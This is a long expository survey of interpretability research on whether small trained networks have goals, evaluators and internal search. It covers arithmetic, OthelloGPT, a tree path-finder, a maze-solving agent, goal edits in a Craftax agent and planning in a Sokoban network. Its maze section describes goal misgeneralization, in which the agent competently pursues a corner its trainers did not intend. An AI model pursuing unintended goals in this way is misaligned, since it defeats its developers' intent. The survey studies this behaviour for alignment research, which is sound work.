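Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the account by rebuilding a number's activations from the line and circles alone and inserting them into a run with a different number. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for copying the original activations and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. The line-and-circles fit did worse than a standard statistical compression of the activations on integer division and on multiplication by 1.5, so it may not fully explain the models' arithmetic.

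The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to a remainder of 2 after division by 5 looks like a narrow rule on its own, but it could also be part of a rotation on the circle of 5. Nikankin and colleagues had regarded earlier evidence of such periodic features as a partial view of a more complex mechanism. Their ablations show that individual neurons have selective effects, but not that the neurons are unrelated rules. For addition, at least, "bag of heuristics" may describe the individual neurons of a more orderly mechanism. Neither account involves search, since a rotation computes one answer without proposing and assessing alternatives.

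### Othello

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then become the player's. OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves from lists of random legal moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet over 99% of its predictions are legal.

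Othello-GPT became well known because it had learned to compute the whole board state, which the first researchers could read only with nonlinear probes. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that linear probes also work if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. These probes are more than 99% accurate from the end of layer four onwards. Editing the activations along the probes' directions changes the predicted moves, so the network uses the board state it computes. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout.

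A 2024 project looked in such a network for a compact procedure for updating the board and a general test for legal moves, but found many local rules instead. For example, one neuron in the second layer implements roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. When B4 or C4 was not the opponent's, it makes mistakes that later layers have to correct.

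Other neurons recognize arrangements of discs that make one particular move legal. Single neurons in three of the later layers recognized about 75% of the game's 1,036 such arrangements almost without error. Switching off these neurons generally made the associated move less likely, though by only 1.5% on average, and hardly affected other moves. The project's members said their best guess was that the model uses a bag of heuristics, but they could not rule out that a compact algorithm exists alongside the rules.

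Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rules. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree that asks up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When Singh and colleagues replaced well-predicted neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but removing those neurons caused a sharp drop in performance. This is unusually direct evidence that the rules capture what those neurons compute.

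The rules leave much unexplained. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one arrangement that makes a move legal, then compared positions containing that arrangement with positions where a different one made the same move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the targeted arrangement and 0.76% of the others. The damage was selective but far from complete in most positions, so other mechanisms must contribute. More than half of layer 5's neurons don't fit short rules, and Singh and colleagues cite other work that found a mechanism for tracking flipped discs that isn't rule-based.

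The 2024 findings qualify the "world model" reading without refuting it. The network still represents the board, and the rules explain how it builds that representation and gets moves from it.

### What sums and legal moves don't require

Neither task involves comparing plans. A sum has one correct answer, and considering the consequences of several answers would not help the model find it. OthelloGPT was trained on random games, in which good and bad moves were equally likely. Its task is to predict which moves are legal, which doesn't require predicting who will win. Training therefore put little pressure on these networks to develop an evaluator, and the lack of one is little evidence about networks that must choose well.

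The transformer architecture may also have favoured local rules in Othello. A person would update the last finished board after each move. A transformer can't do this within its layers, because a board finished in a late layer is not available to the early layers when they process the next move. It must work out the changes from up to 60 moves in eight layers, mostly in parallel, and many local rules may be close to the best method it has. A recurrent network might learn something more compact because it can carry a finished board forward.

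The studies show that heuristics can be enough to produce behaviour that looks as though it follows a short algorithm. But training doesn't always produce heuristics, as a small network trained to find paths shows.

### A path-finder with a goal marker

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters on trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's edges in shuffled order, then names a goal, which is always a leaf (a node at the end of a branch), and the root. The network must output the path from root to goal, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

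Suppose the root, 1, leads to 2 and 3, node 2 leads to 4 and 5, and the goal is 5. The network works backwards from the goal, because working forwards would mean choosing between 2 and 3 without knowing which leads to 5. The first layer joins the two ends of each edge and copies the goal, 5, to the position where the network will make its prediction. The next layer finds the edge that ends at 5 and copies its start, 2. The layer after that finds the edge that ends at 2 and starts at the root, so the first step must be to 2. Each layer after the first climbs one level, for up to five levels.

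Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing a layer's attention output with its output on a different tree. They chose trees with the same node at the level that layer should have reached, so the swap should not reduce performance if their account was right. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept nearly all its performance. They examined only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although the network had trained on shuffled lists.

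For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores the partial paths at spare positions in the input and joins them. Alongside this algorithm, the same small network has a fallback heuristic that favours the current node's children if they are not leaves. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same puzzle in a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps. Such a network can write a longer chain of steps instead of using extra layers, first tracing the path from goal to root and then reversing it.

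The backward-climbing algorithm has a goal marker, the copy of the goal's name from which the climb starts, but no evaluator. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, so the network never has to compare alternatives on the way up, and it doesn't score routes. The algorithm isn't searching by the four criteria, though it fits John Wentworth's broader idea of a general-purpose search, which takes a goal and returns a plan.

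It should also be easy to retarget within limits. If someone overwrote the marker with another leaf before the climb began, the same mechanism should find the path to that leaf. The network would then pass a swap test, even on a tree it had never seen, without having an evaluator to swap. To find evidence of an evaluator, an experimenter needs a goal that can't be specified by naming a single node, such as reaching whichever leaf is currently worth most. The network would have to compare the leaves' values to pursue that goal, and the climb doesn't compare them.

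## A maze solver and a Craftax player whose goals were edited

Two projects have tried to give a trained agent a new goal by editing its internals. In the first, changing one number drew a maze-solving network towards a chosen square. In the second, a game-playing agent took up a new task after a researcher replaced at most 1% of its weights. Neither result shows by itself that the agent had an evaluator to edit, because changing the location an agent heads for or strengthening one of its heuristics would also redirect it.

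### A maze network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze, and reaching the cheese ends the episode with a reward of 10. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to each square. Training took 200 million steps in 100,000 mazes, and the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The network has 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives a small picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for five actions (moving in each of four directions and staying put).

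When the cheese is not in the top-right corner, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the network competently pursues a goal that its trainers did not intend. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese along the path, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was longer.

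The straight-line distance should not matter to a planner, since the mouse has to walk around the walls. Its apparent influence suggests a rule that responds to cheese nearby in the picture. The evidence is only correlational, though, and the straight-line distance and path length from the fork tend to increase together. Mini and colleagues are more confident that path length matters than that straight-line distance does.

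Langosco and colleagues trained 15 such networks, with the cheese confined to regions from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares. The networks trained on the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares at all. One would expect this from Hubinger and colleagues' argument about uniform environments, because a network whose target hardly ever moves can do well with a rule for reaching one corner.

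### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, with 32,768 activations in total. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was.

To check that these channels track the cheese, they replaced the channels' activations with those from other mazes. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The first figure should be well below 100%, because two cheese locations can lie along the same branch. The second suggests that the channels also carry some information about other features of the maze.

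A broader measure gave a weaker contrast. Averaged over all squares of 30 mazes, the action probabilities changed by 1.26% when the replacement came from a maze with cheese in a random place, and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues considered the contrast somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's location.

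They then tried to steer the mouse by setting one activation in one of the channels to +5.5, at the grid position of a chosen square, without editing anything else. In many mazes the mouse went to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese. In others it ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

Mini and colleagues adjusted the size of the edit by hand on one maze but did not train it on examples of the new behaviour, so the mouse must have reached the chosen squares with route-finding the network already had.

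### How far the mouse could be steered

Mini and colleagues measured their control over the mouse by how likely it was to take the direct path to a target. For a path of t steps, they multiplied the probabilities of the correct moves and took the t-th root:

(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_t)^(1/t)

The result is an average probability per step. On 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing one channel gave a mean of 0.647 over all possible target squares, and editing all 11 gave 0.695.

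These figures are average probabilities for individual moves, so 0.695 does not mean that the mouse reached seven targets in ten. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a wrong move only 0.647^10 of the time, or about 1.3%. The actual success rate can't be calculated this way, because the averages combine easy and hard squares and because a mouse that makes a wrong move can turn back and still reach the target.

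The edit worked best for squares near the path from the start to the top-right corner. With seven of the channels edited, the average probability per step was about 0.9 for squares on this path and below 0.3 for squares about 25 steps away from it. Some of the success near the path came from the mouse's existing tendency to follow it, so Mini and colleagues also divided each probability by the unedited network's. The edit increased the probability at every distance, though it remained low for remote squares.

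Placing real cheese on a target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of these edits did. The effect of real cheese is the most that an edit to the cheese's location could achieve. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms for pursuing cheese that they did not find. Even real cheese does not reliably attract the mouse when placed far from the corner, so unedited channels do not explain all of the edits' failures there.

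The mouse's tendency to head for the top-right corner seems to be partly separate. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that its open squares extended further up at the top right, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this difference to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so.

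They also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting it greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the fork. Adding the corner difference while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

### A new location or a new evaluator

Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations and describe their edits as using the network's "internal motivational API", meaning an interface to whatever motivates it. A more modest description is that the channels hold the cheese's location and the rest of the network responds to an edited location as it would to a real one.

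Several of their results fit the modest description better. When the researchers copied in the channels from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored the supposed cheese, as it often ignores real cheese there. The edit changed the cheese's apparent location but not the balance between cheese and corner. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

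Adding the cheese vector did not change how often the mouse turned towards the cheese. If the vector represented how much the cheese was worth, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to give up the corner for the cheese. The result would make sense if the vector represents the presence of cheese at a certain place, because adding it would then give the rest of the network no new information.

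The difference matters because an evaluator assigns value to kinds of things, wherever they are. Suppose an experimenter wants the mouse to collect coins, and the network can recognize them. With a separable evaluator, the experimenter would raise the value of coins once, and the mouse would go to them in every maze. With the location edit, the experimenter has to do the evaluation for each maze, by deciding which square is best and writing it into the channels.

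Three further tests could distinguish the two kinds of edit.

- Move the target after making the edit. A new value should still apply to the object in its new place, while an edited location stays where the experimenter put it.
- Try to make the mouse avoid something. A value can be negative, but a mark that means "cheese is here" has no obvious opposite, and erasing it only makes the mouse indifferent.
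- Measure what the mouse gives up. If cheese has become worth more, the mouse should leave the path to the corner for cheese that was previously too far away.

The corner difference comes closest to passing the last of these. Mini and colleagues suggest that it increases the priority of reaching the corner. But they computed it from a maze with more open squares at the top right, so it may instead make the network respond as if such squares were there. If it encoded a priority, subtracting it should have weakened the network's tendency to go to the corner.

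Arguably, the location is all the goal this network needs. It was trained with a single kind of target, so it didn't have to store the value of cheese separately from its location. John Wentworth's proposal also allows an engineer to redirect a search by setting its input, and a destination is a kind of input. On this view, Mini and colleagues did retarget the network, within limits, much as one could retarget the path-finding transformer by overwriting its goal marker. But this works only for goals that amount to reaching a known place, and Wentworth wanted to aim an AI at something like human values, which nobody could specify as a location.

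Mini and colleagues did not trace how later layers turn a marked square into a move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, a follow-up on the same network, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer can be read as instructions to go up, right, down or left. Following these instructions leads to the cheese when it is in the training region, but they often point towards the top-right corner when it is elsewhere. At this layer, the network seems to represent directions rather than scored destinations, though it could still have compared destinations in an earlier layer.

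### Looking for goals in a Craftax agent

A maze-solving mouse that only looks for cheese may have little use for an evaluator, so Thomas Bush looked for one in a Craftax agent, which has more to do. His *Searching for Goals*, a 2025 write-up of preliminary research, describes a small-scale attempt at the retargeting that Wentworth proposed.

The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. It earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement in an episode. Many achievements depend on others. To mine stone, for example, the agent must first collect wood, build a crafting table and make a wooden pickaxe. Bush chose the game because he thought that tasks with many prerequisites but the same basic skills might encourage the agent to learn a general way of reasoning about goals. He considers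 retargeting infeasible in Sokoban, where the interventions in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed an agent's plan but not its goal.

Bush trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters for 1 billion steps. It received a symbolic description of its surroundings instead of a picture, and could draw on a store of its past observations. He then trained linear probes on its activations to predict what it would do next:

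- which achievement it would complete
- which kind of item it would gather
- which item it would craft
- which visible square it would interact with

Bush's probes were accurate, but so were baseline probes trained on the raw observation. Someone who can see the agent's surroundings and inventory can often tell what it should do next. An agent that has no wood and is standing beside a tree will probably gather some. Bush also tried to steer the agent by adding the probes' learned directions to its activations, but this did not make it pursue other goals.

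He concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The probe results alone would not justify this. If the agent worked out its next target from what it could see and stored the result, a probe on the observation could still do as well as a probe on the activations. A better test would compare the probes at moments when the agent's surroundings look the same but it then acts differently, for example because of something it saw earlier. The failed steering attempts are more informative, but they cover only these four kinds of target and the directions that linear probes find. The agent might also keep its goals in its weights, where no probe of its activations would find them.

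### Grafting a new task onto the agent

Bush's second approach was to edit the weights. He fine-tuned a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows. He heavily penalized changes to the weights to keep the changes small. He then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. He did this for 12 rewards: hunting four kinds of creature, gathering four materials, making torches or arrows, and placing stone on water or lava.

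Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned copy on the new reward. Bush measured this over 1,000 episodes for each reward. On the measure used for swap tests, the transplant closed about 100% of the gap between the unedited agent and one trained for the new goal.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a fuller version of the same write-up, also examines which weights changed. Bush fine-tuned the agent five times on each reward, with different random worlds, and found that many of the most-changed weights were the same in all five runs. This is very unlikely to be chance. If each run had picked 25,000 of the 5 million weights at random, the expected number common to all five would be

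5,000,000 × 0.005^5 ≈ 0.000016

Some weights might have changed a lot whatever the reward was, which would also produce an overlap, so Bush's comparison of different rewards is useful too. The weights for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped considerably, as one might expect, since both tasks require exploring and fighting.

He also grafted the weights for two rewards into the agent at once, averaging any weights that appeared in both sets. For the most part, the agent then pursued both goals and kept much of the improvement on each. This is evidence against the agent having a single slot for its current goal, since a second goal in the same slot should have interfered with the first.

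### Two readings of the graft

Bush considers two explanations. The transplanted weights may belong to an evaluator that judges how attractive actions are for different goals, in which case fine-tuning makes one goal count for more. Or the agent may have a set of habits, each active in certain situations, and fine-tuning may strengthen the habits that happen to serve the new reward. For example, the graft for coal might just make the agent more likely to mine coal when it sees some.

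The combination result fits both explanations. If an evaluator stored a separate value for each outcome, raising the values of cows and coal would make the agent pursue both, but so would strengthening two separate habits. Success at tasks with several steps doesn't distinguish between them either. An agent with the torch graft has to collect wood and coal and bring them to a crafting table, but the original agent had already learned to do this for its ordinary rewards.

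The two readings differ from each other, and from the maze edit, in what an edit should achieve in new circumstances.

| What the edit changes | When the surroundings change | When the goal is new to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A location | The experimenter must find and enter the new location | Works only if the experimenter can say where to go |
| The strength of a habit | Works where the situations that trigger the habit still occur | Fails, because there is no habit to strengthen |
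| An evaluator | Keeps working, if the agent can still find a way to the goal | Works if the agent can represent the goal and propose ways of reaching it |

An experimenter could separate the last two in Craftax by changing how the agent has to obtain something. Suppose the grafted agent values coal, and the usual deposits are gone, but a chest it knows how to open contains some. An agent that evaluates outcomes should go to the chest once it has learned what is inside, while one with a stronger mining habit would probably keep looking for something to mine.

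Another option is to subtract the graft's weight changes instead of adding them. If the changes store a value for coal, the agent should lose interest in coal for its own sake but still collect it when it needs a torch. If they strengthen a habit of mining coal, subtracting them should disrupt torch-making too.

Bush calls his results inconclusive but leans towards habits. He thinks the agent probably doesn't evaluate actions by long-term planning, and compares the weights to an immediate association between a situation and a response. He concludes that the agent has "(at least partially) retargetable goal-conditioned reflexes" but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning. The claim about reflexes seems well supported, at least for the tasks he tried. The claim about reasoning rests mostly on two methods failing to find it in one small agent, which could still plan in a way that neither method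 detects.

Craftax may also be a less favourable place to find a separable evaluator than it looks. The agent has many tasks, but the list of rewards never changed during its original training. The agent was never assigned coal in one episode and cows in the next, so a replaceable goal could have helped only with subgoals.

### Why a graft is weaker than a swap

Wentworth's proposal requires engineers to find the search's target and write in a new one. Bush's method instead starts by training a copy of the agent on the new goal, for one-twentieth as many steps as the original training. The graft shows that the necessary changes can fit into a small part of the network, but those changes came from fine-tuning, and anyone who can fine-tune an agent on the new goal can use that agent directly.

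The method also requires a reward for the new goal. A program can count dead cows, but nobody has a comparable measure of human values or of what a user intends.

The small size of the graft also doesn't show that the agent previously kept its goals in those weights. The penalty on changes encouraged fine-tuning to find a compact solution, and a small addition can alter behaviour from many places in a network. The larger grafts, with fifty thousand weights, could also hold a lot of new learning, unlike the single activation edited in the maze experiment. This explanation is less plausible for a graft of 500 weights.

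The result is further limited because the agent already had a reason to pursue all 12 tasks. It had been rewarded for most of them before, and Bush chose the two that involve placing stone because they help it get around. He acknowledges that the weights seem tied to specific goals and that it is unclear how to use his method for arbitrary ones. He suggests that this may matter less for agents built on language models, which could have learned about almost any goal from their training text. But a model could have learned about a goal without having weights that make it pursue that goal.

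### Other experiments with goals in agents

Developers can avoid this editing by building an agent that accepts different goals from the start. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Craftax agent that outputs values and actions for every goal together, so it can learn about all of them from each experience. One could redirect such an agent by selecting another goal's outputs, but it might still have learned a separate set of habits for every goal.

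*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarizes a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town about a maze agent that pursues several targets in sequence. Mini and colleagues described channels that track the cheese, whereas the thesis found that the network tends to reuse learned patterns in the same channels as it switches between targets. The network uses negative activations to mark regions of interest. Since the same channel can help the agent pursue several targets, it is less safe to interpret one channel as one goal.

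An agent in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) comes closer to having an editable evaluator. It represents each state and its goal as lists of numbers, and the researchers argue that the similarity between a state's list and the goal's acts as an internal reward. When they made a patch of the environment match the goal's representation, the agent often went out of its way to visit the patch, even when it then reached the real goal. In another test, they gave every state in one of four rooms the negative of the goal's representation, and the agent found routes to the goal that avoided that room.

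A mark for the cheese's location could not easily produce the second result, because the edit made a region unattractive and the agent still reached its goal. The edit resembles a score edit applied to states instead of actions. However, the researchers proposed using such edits to control the agent during training as well as afterwards. If the agent keeps learning while the edit is in place, it may learn the detour through practice. To show that the agent can replan, an experimenter would have to freeze the weights and then change which room is unattractive.

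*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a test that would address the main weakness of Bush's graft. The author trained a small network to pick up keys on a 4 × 4 grid. In alternating phases, either purple or blue keys earned a reward of nearly 1, and all other keys earned 0.1. Each phase was too short for the network to learn the task from scratch, but after some initial training it reached an average reward of about 0.9 to 0.95 by the end of most phases, for both colours. The author takes this as a sign that part of the network stays the same across phases while a separate part determines which colour it seeks.

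The plan was to find that part and edit it so that the agent collected keys of a colour it had never been trained to prefer, such as yellow. The post reports only the alternating training, not the edit. If such an edit worked, it would be an advance on both the maze and the Craftax experiments, because the keys appear in random places and no copy of the agent would have trained on the new goal. It still might not show that the agent searches, since a rule such as "approach the nearest key of colour X" also has a replaceable target.

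## A Sokoban network that builds its plan internally

The maze and Craftax edits changed what an agent went after, but nobody traced in detail how either agent worked out what to do. Researchers have traced much of this process in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They have read its plans dozens of moves ahead, altered them, and found many of the weights that build them. It is probably the most fully described learned planner. The network compares alternative paths, but whether it has a separable evaluator depends on what makes one path stronger than another inside it.

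### The game and the network

A Sokoban player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The training levels are 10 × 10 squares, including a border of walls, with four boxes and four targets each. The network earns 1 point for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, earns 10 for finishing and loses 0.1 for every step. The median solution takes 30 steps, which would earn 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points if no box left its target. A few extra steps therefore reduce the reward much less than a wrong push, which can lose the network most of it.

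Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Most later work studies DRC(3,3), a recurrent network with three layers that all run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid that matches the board, much as in the maze network. A layer updates each square of a channel by applying a small set of weights, called a kernel, to that square and its immediate neighbors. The same kernel applies everywhere on the board, and information travels mostly one square at a time.

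A model-free algorithm trained the network's 1.29 million weights from rewards alone. The network has no built-in tree search or model of what pushes do, but DRC networks rival MuZero, which runs a tree search on a learned model of its environment.

### Signs of a plan

Guez and colleagues found that DRC networks solve more levels if they have time to think first. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained a DRC(3,3) and gave it "thinking steps", during which it sees the opening position again and its moves have no effect. Six of these steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with thinking steps, the network without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the other boxes.

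The agent also delays without any prompting, and these delays seem to serve as computing time. Early in a level it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles, most of which began within the first five steps. Forcing the network to take six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early ones. They also retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, that carried a smaller penalty than walking. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agent stood still, while the total number of steps it spent in cycles stayed roughly constant.

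Extra time would help both a network that searches and one that applies fixed rules but needs several rounds to spread information across the board, so behaviour could not show which kind this was. The researchers therefore trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. In the 2024 study, such a probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

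Thomas Bush, who later studied the Craftax agent, and his coauthors used very similar probes in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board, whereas in Craftax the two kinds of probe did about equally well. It is rarely obvious from a Sokoban board which way a box will go 30 moves later, so the network had presumably computed it.

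They also edited the plan, using levels with a short and a long route for either the agent or one of the boxes. To make the network choose the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. Edits to the third layer worked best, with the agent solving the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases when the choice concerned its own path and 80.6% when it concerned a box's. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

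These results show that the network has a plan and acts on it, but not that it found the plan by search. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search much as the first three criteria do, allowing partial plans as candidates. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. A probe for the value of each plan had failed, and they had found no sign of two plans present at once. The thinking time a level needed also did not correlate with the number of positions A* had to examine.

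Bush and colleagues thought the network evaluated its plans, but their evidence consisted of examples. In one, the decoded plan first took a box along a shorter route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one. In another, the plan switched a box to a different target. Evaluation might explain these changes, but so might a second rule overriding the first. Distinguishing the two explanations required finding the mechanism that changed the plan.

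### Channels that hold the path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the same network and studied it without needing probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified what most of them represent.

| Kind of channel | Number | What a strong activation on a square represents |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box from here in the channel's direction |
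| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will step from here in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | Future movement in any of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | A target, or sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the first three kinds path channels. Anyone who knows the channels' labels can read a route off the grid. For example, if a box has to move two squares down and then two to the right, a box-down channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a box-right channel on the next two.

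Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one after the other. The network handles this with separate channels for different time spans. Short-term channels represent moves up to about ten steps ahead, and long-term channels represent those roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. A long-term channel stores the second push until the first box has crossed, and the push then transfers to a short-term channel.

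The network turns a box's path into a move in stages. Agent-movement channels copy the box's path, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand, and add a walking route to the box. Next-action channels then pick out the step at the agent's current square, and the final layers convert this step into the output.

To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier, while letting the channels recompute whatever they could from the board and the rest of the network. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels does not fully explain this difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The network therefore carries its plan from move to move mainly in the path channels, though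 the others contribute something.

They also edited the channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent change its next move. Edits to the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, and edits to the agent-movement channels worked 53.2% of the time. They attribute the lower figure to the many situations in which the agent is pushing a box and the agent-movement channels have no influence. Edits to the next-action channels worked about 99% of the time, but this is weak evidence about planning because these channels are close to the output. All these edits were based on the channels' labels and were not trained to have a large effect, so they are less exposed to the inflation that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured in learned interventions.

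### Growing a path from both ends

Because each channel has an interpretable meaning, the weights between channels can be interpreted too. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network starts building a path from both ends. Some kernels respond to a box in the picture by activating a few squares ahead of it in each direction it might go. Others respond to a target by activating squares from which a push would bring a box closer to it.

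Other kernels extend these beginnings into longer paths. When a box-right channel is active on one square, a forward kernel activates the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel does the same in reverse, starting from the target. Turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a path usually runs straight until something stops it. Walls, boxes and targets add negative values that keep the path from extending past them.

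The extension kernels work as a partial model of the game, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. The network learned this without being trained to predict the next position. The same kernels also serve every box, every target and every part of the board. This looks like the reusable routine that John Wentworth expected, which accepts different destinations, but much of the reuse comes from the architecture, since a convolutional layer applies the same kernels to every square whatever it learns. The agent-movement channels also have their own extension kernels for finding a path to a box, so training seems to have produced a second copy of the routine for that subproblem instead of reusing the first with a new destination.

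The routine generalizes well beyond the training levels. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the network revises its plan when walls appear or disappear during a level. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers, which accept only 10 × 10 boards, with small probes. The network then solved some levels with three to four times the area of its training levels. But it could not solve a simple zigzag corridor on a board larger than 15 × 15, however much time it had.

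This failure occurs because activation fades as a path grows, and on a large board it disappears before the two ends meet. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, and the network then solved zigzags up to 25 × 25. With larger multipliers, it could fail to back out of a wrong path. The successful edit made the planning more powerful without changing its goal, which is good evidence that they had understood how the plan grows.

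### Backing out of dead ends

A path that continues straight whenever possible will often hit a wall. The network then backtracks by sending a negative signal along the failed path.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this on a 20 × 20 level. A path growing backward from the target reached a junction where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight because the kernels for straight extension are stronger. It later had to turn and then hit another wall, where the channel's activation became strongly negative. The extension kernels pass on negative values in the same way as positive ones, so they carried the negative value back along the path square by square. This weakened the path as far back as the junction, which allowed the turn there to gain strength. The new branch then met the path growing from the box, which completed the agent's route.

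To test this explanation, they forced the activation at the wall to be positive. The path no longer backed out, and the network planned to push the box straight through the wall.

They then repeated the test on 512 levels, picking moments when a square on a path had lost more than half its activation in a single step and a neighbouring square had just become negative. If the negative value caused the loss, forcing it to be positive should prevent the loss. It did so in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, which is strong evidence for long-term plans, but in only 48.9% of cases in the short-term channels. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that negative values in short-term channels also help choose between paths and avoid getting boxes stuck, so many of these cases may not have involved backtracking. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by filtering those cases out.

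The Sokoban network backtracks, unlike the path-finder that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, which never had to reject anything. The Sokoban network starts down a path, detects that the path fails and tries another.

### How one path wins

When several paths are open, the kernels between the short-term box channels make different directions at the same square suppress one another, while each direction reinforces itself. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

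A simplified version with made-up weights shows why a small lead can settle the choice. Let a and b be the activations of "down" and "right" at one square, and update both in every round by

a ← 1.5a − 0.5b
b ← 1.5b − 0.5a

Each round doubles the gap between the two and leaves their sum unchanged. If "down" starts at 0.55 and "right" at 0.50, they reach 0.925 and 0.125 after four rounds, and "right" falls below zero in the fifth.

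The real network behaves much like this. On a level with two equally good routes for a box, both routes were active at first with similar strength. Within the first two steps, the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so the network can store later pushes without suppressing them.

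This answers one of the doubts from 2024. The network does represent two paths at once, at least briefly and for a single box, and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

The competition between directions appears early in training. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the average weight from a direction to itself with the average weight from it to other directions at checkpoints of the main network. The pattern, in which directions reinforce themselves and suppress each other, was complete after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the 2 billion training steps.

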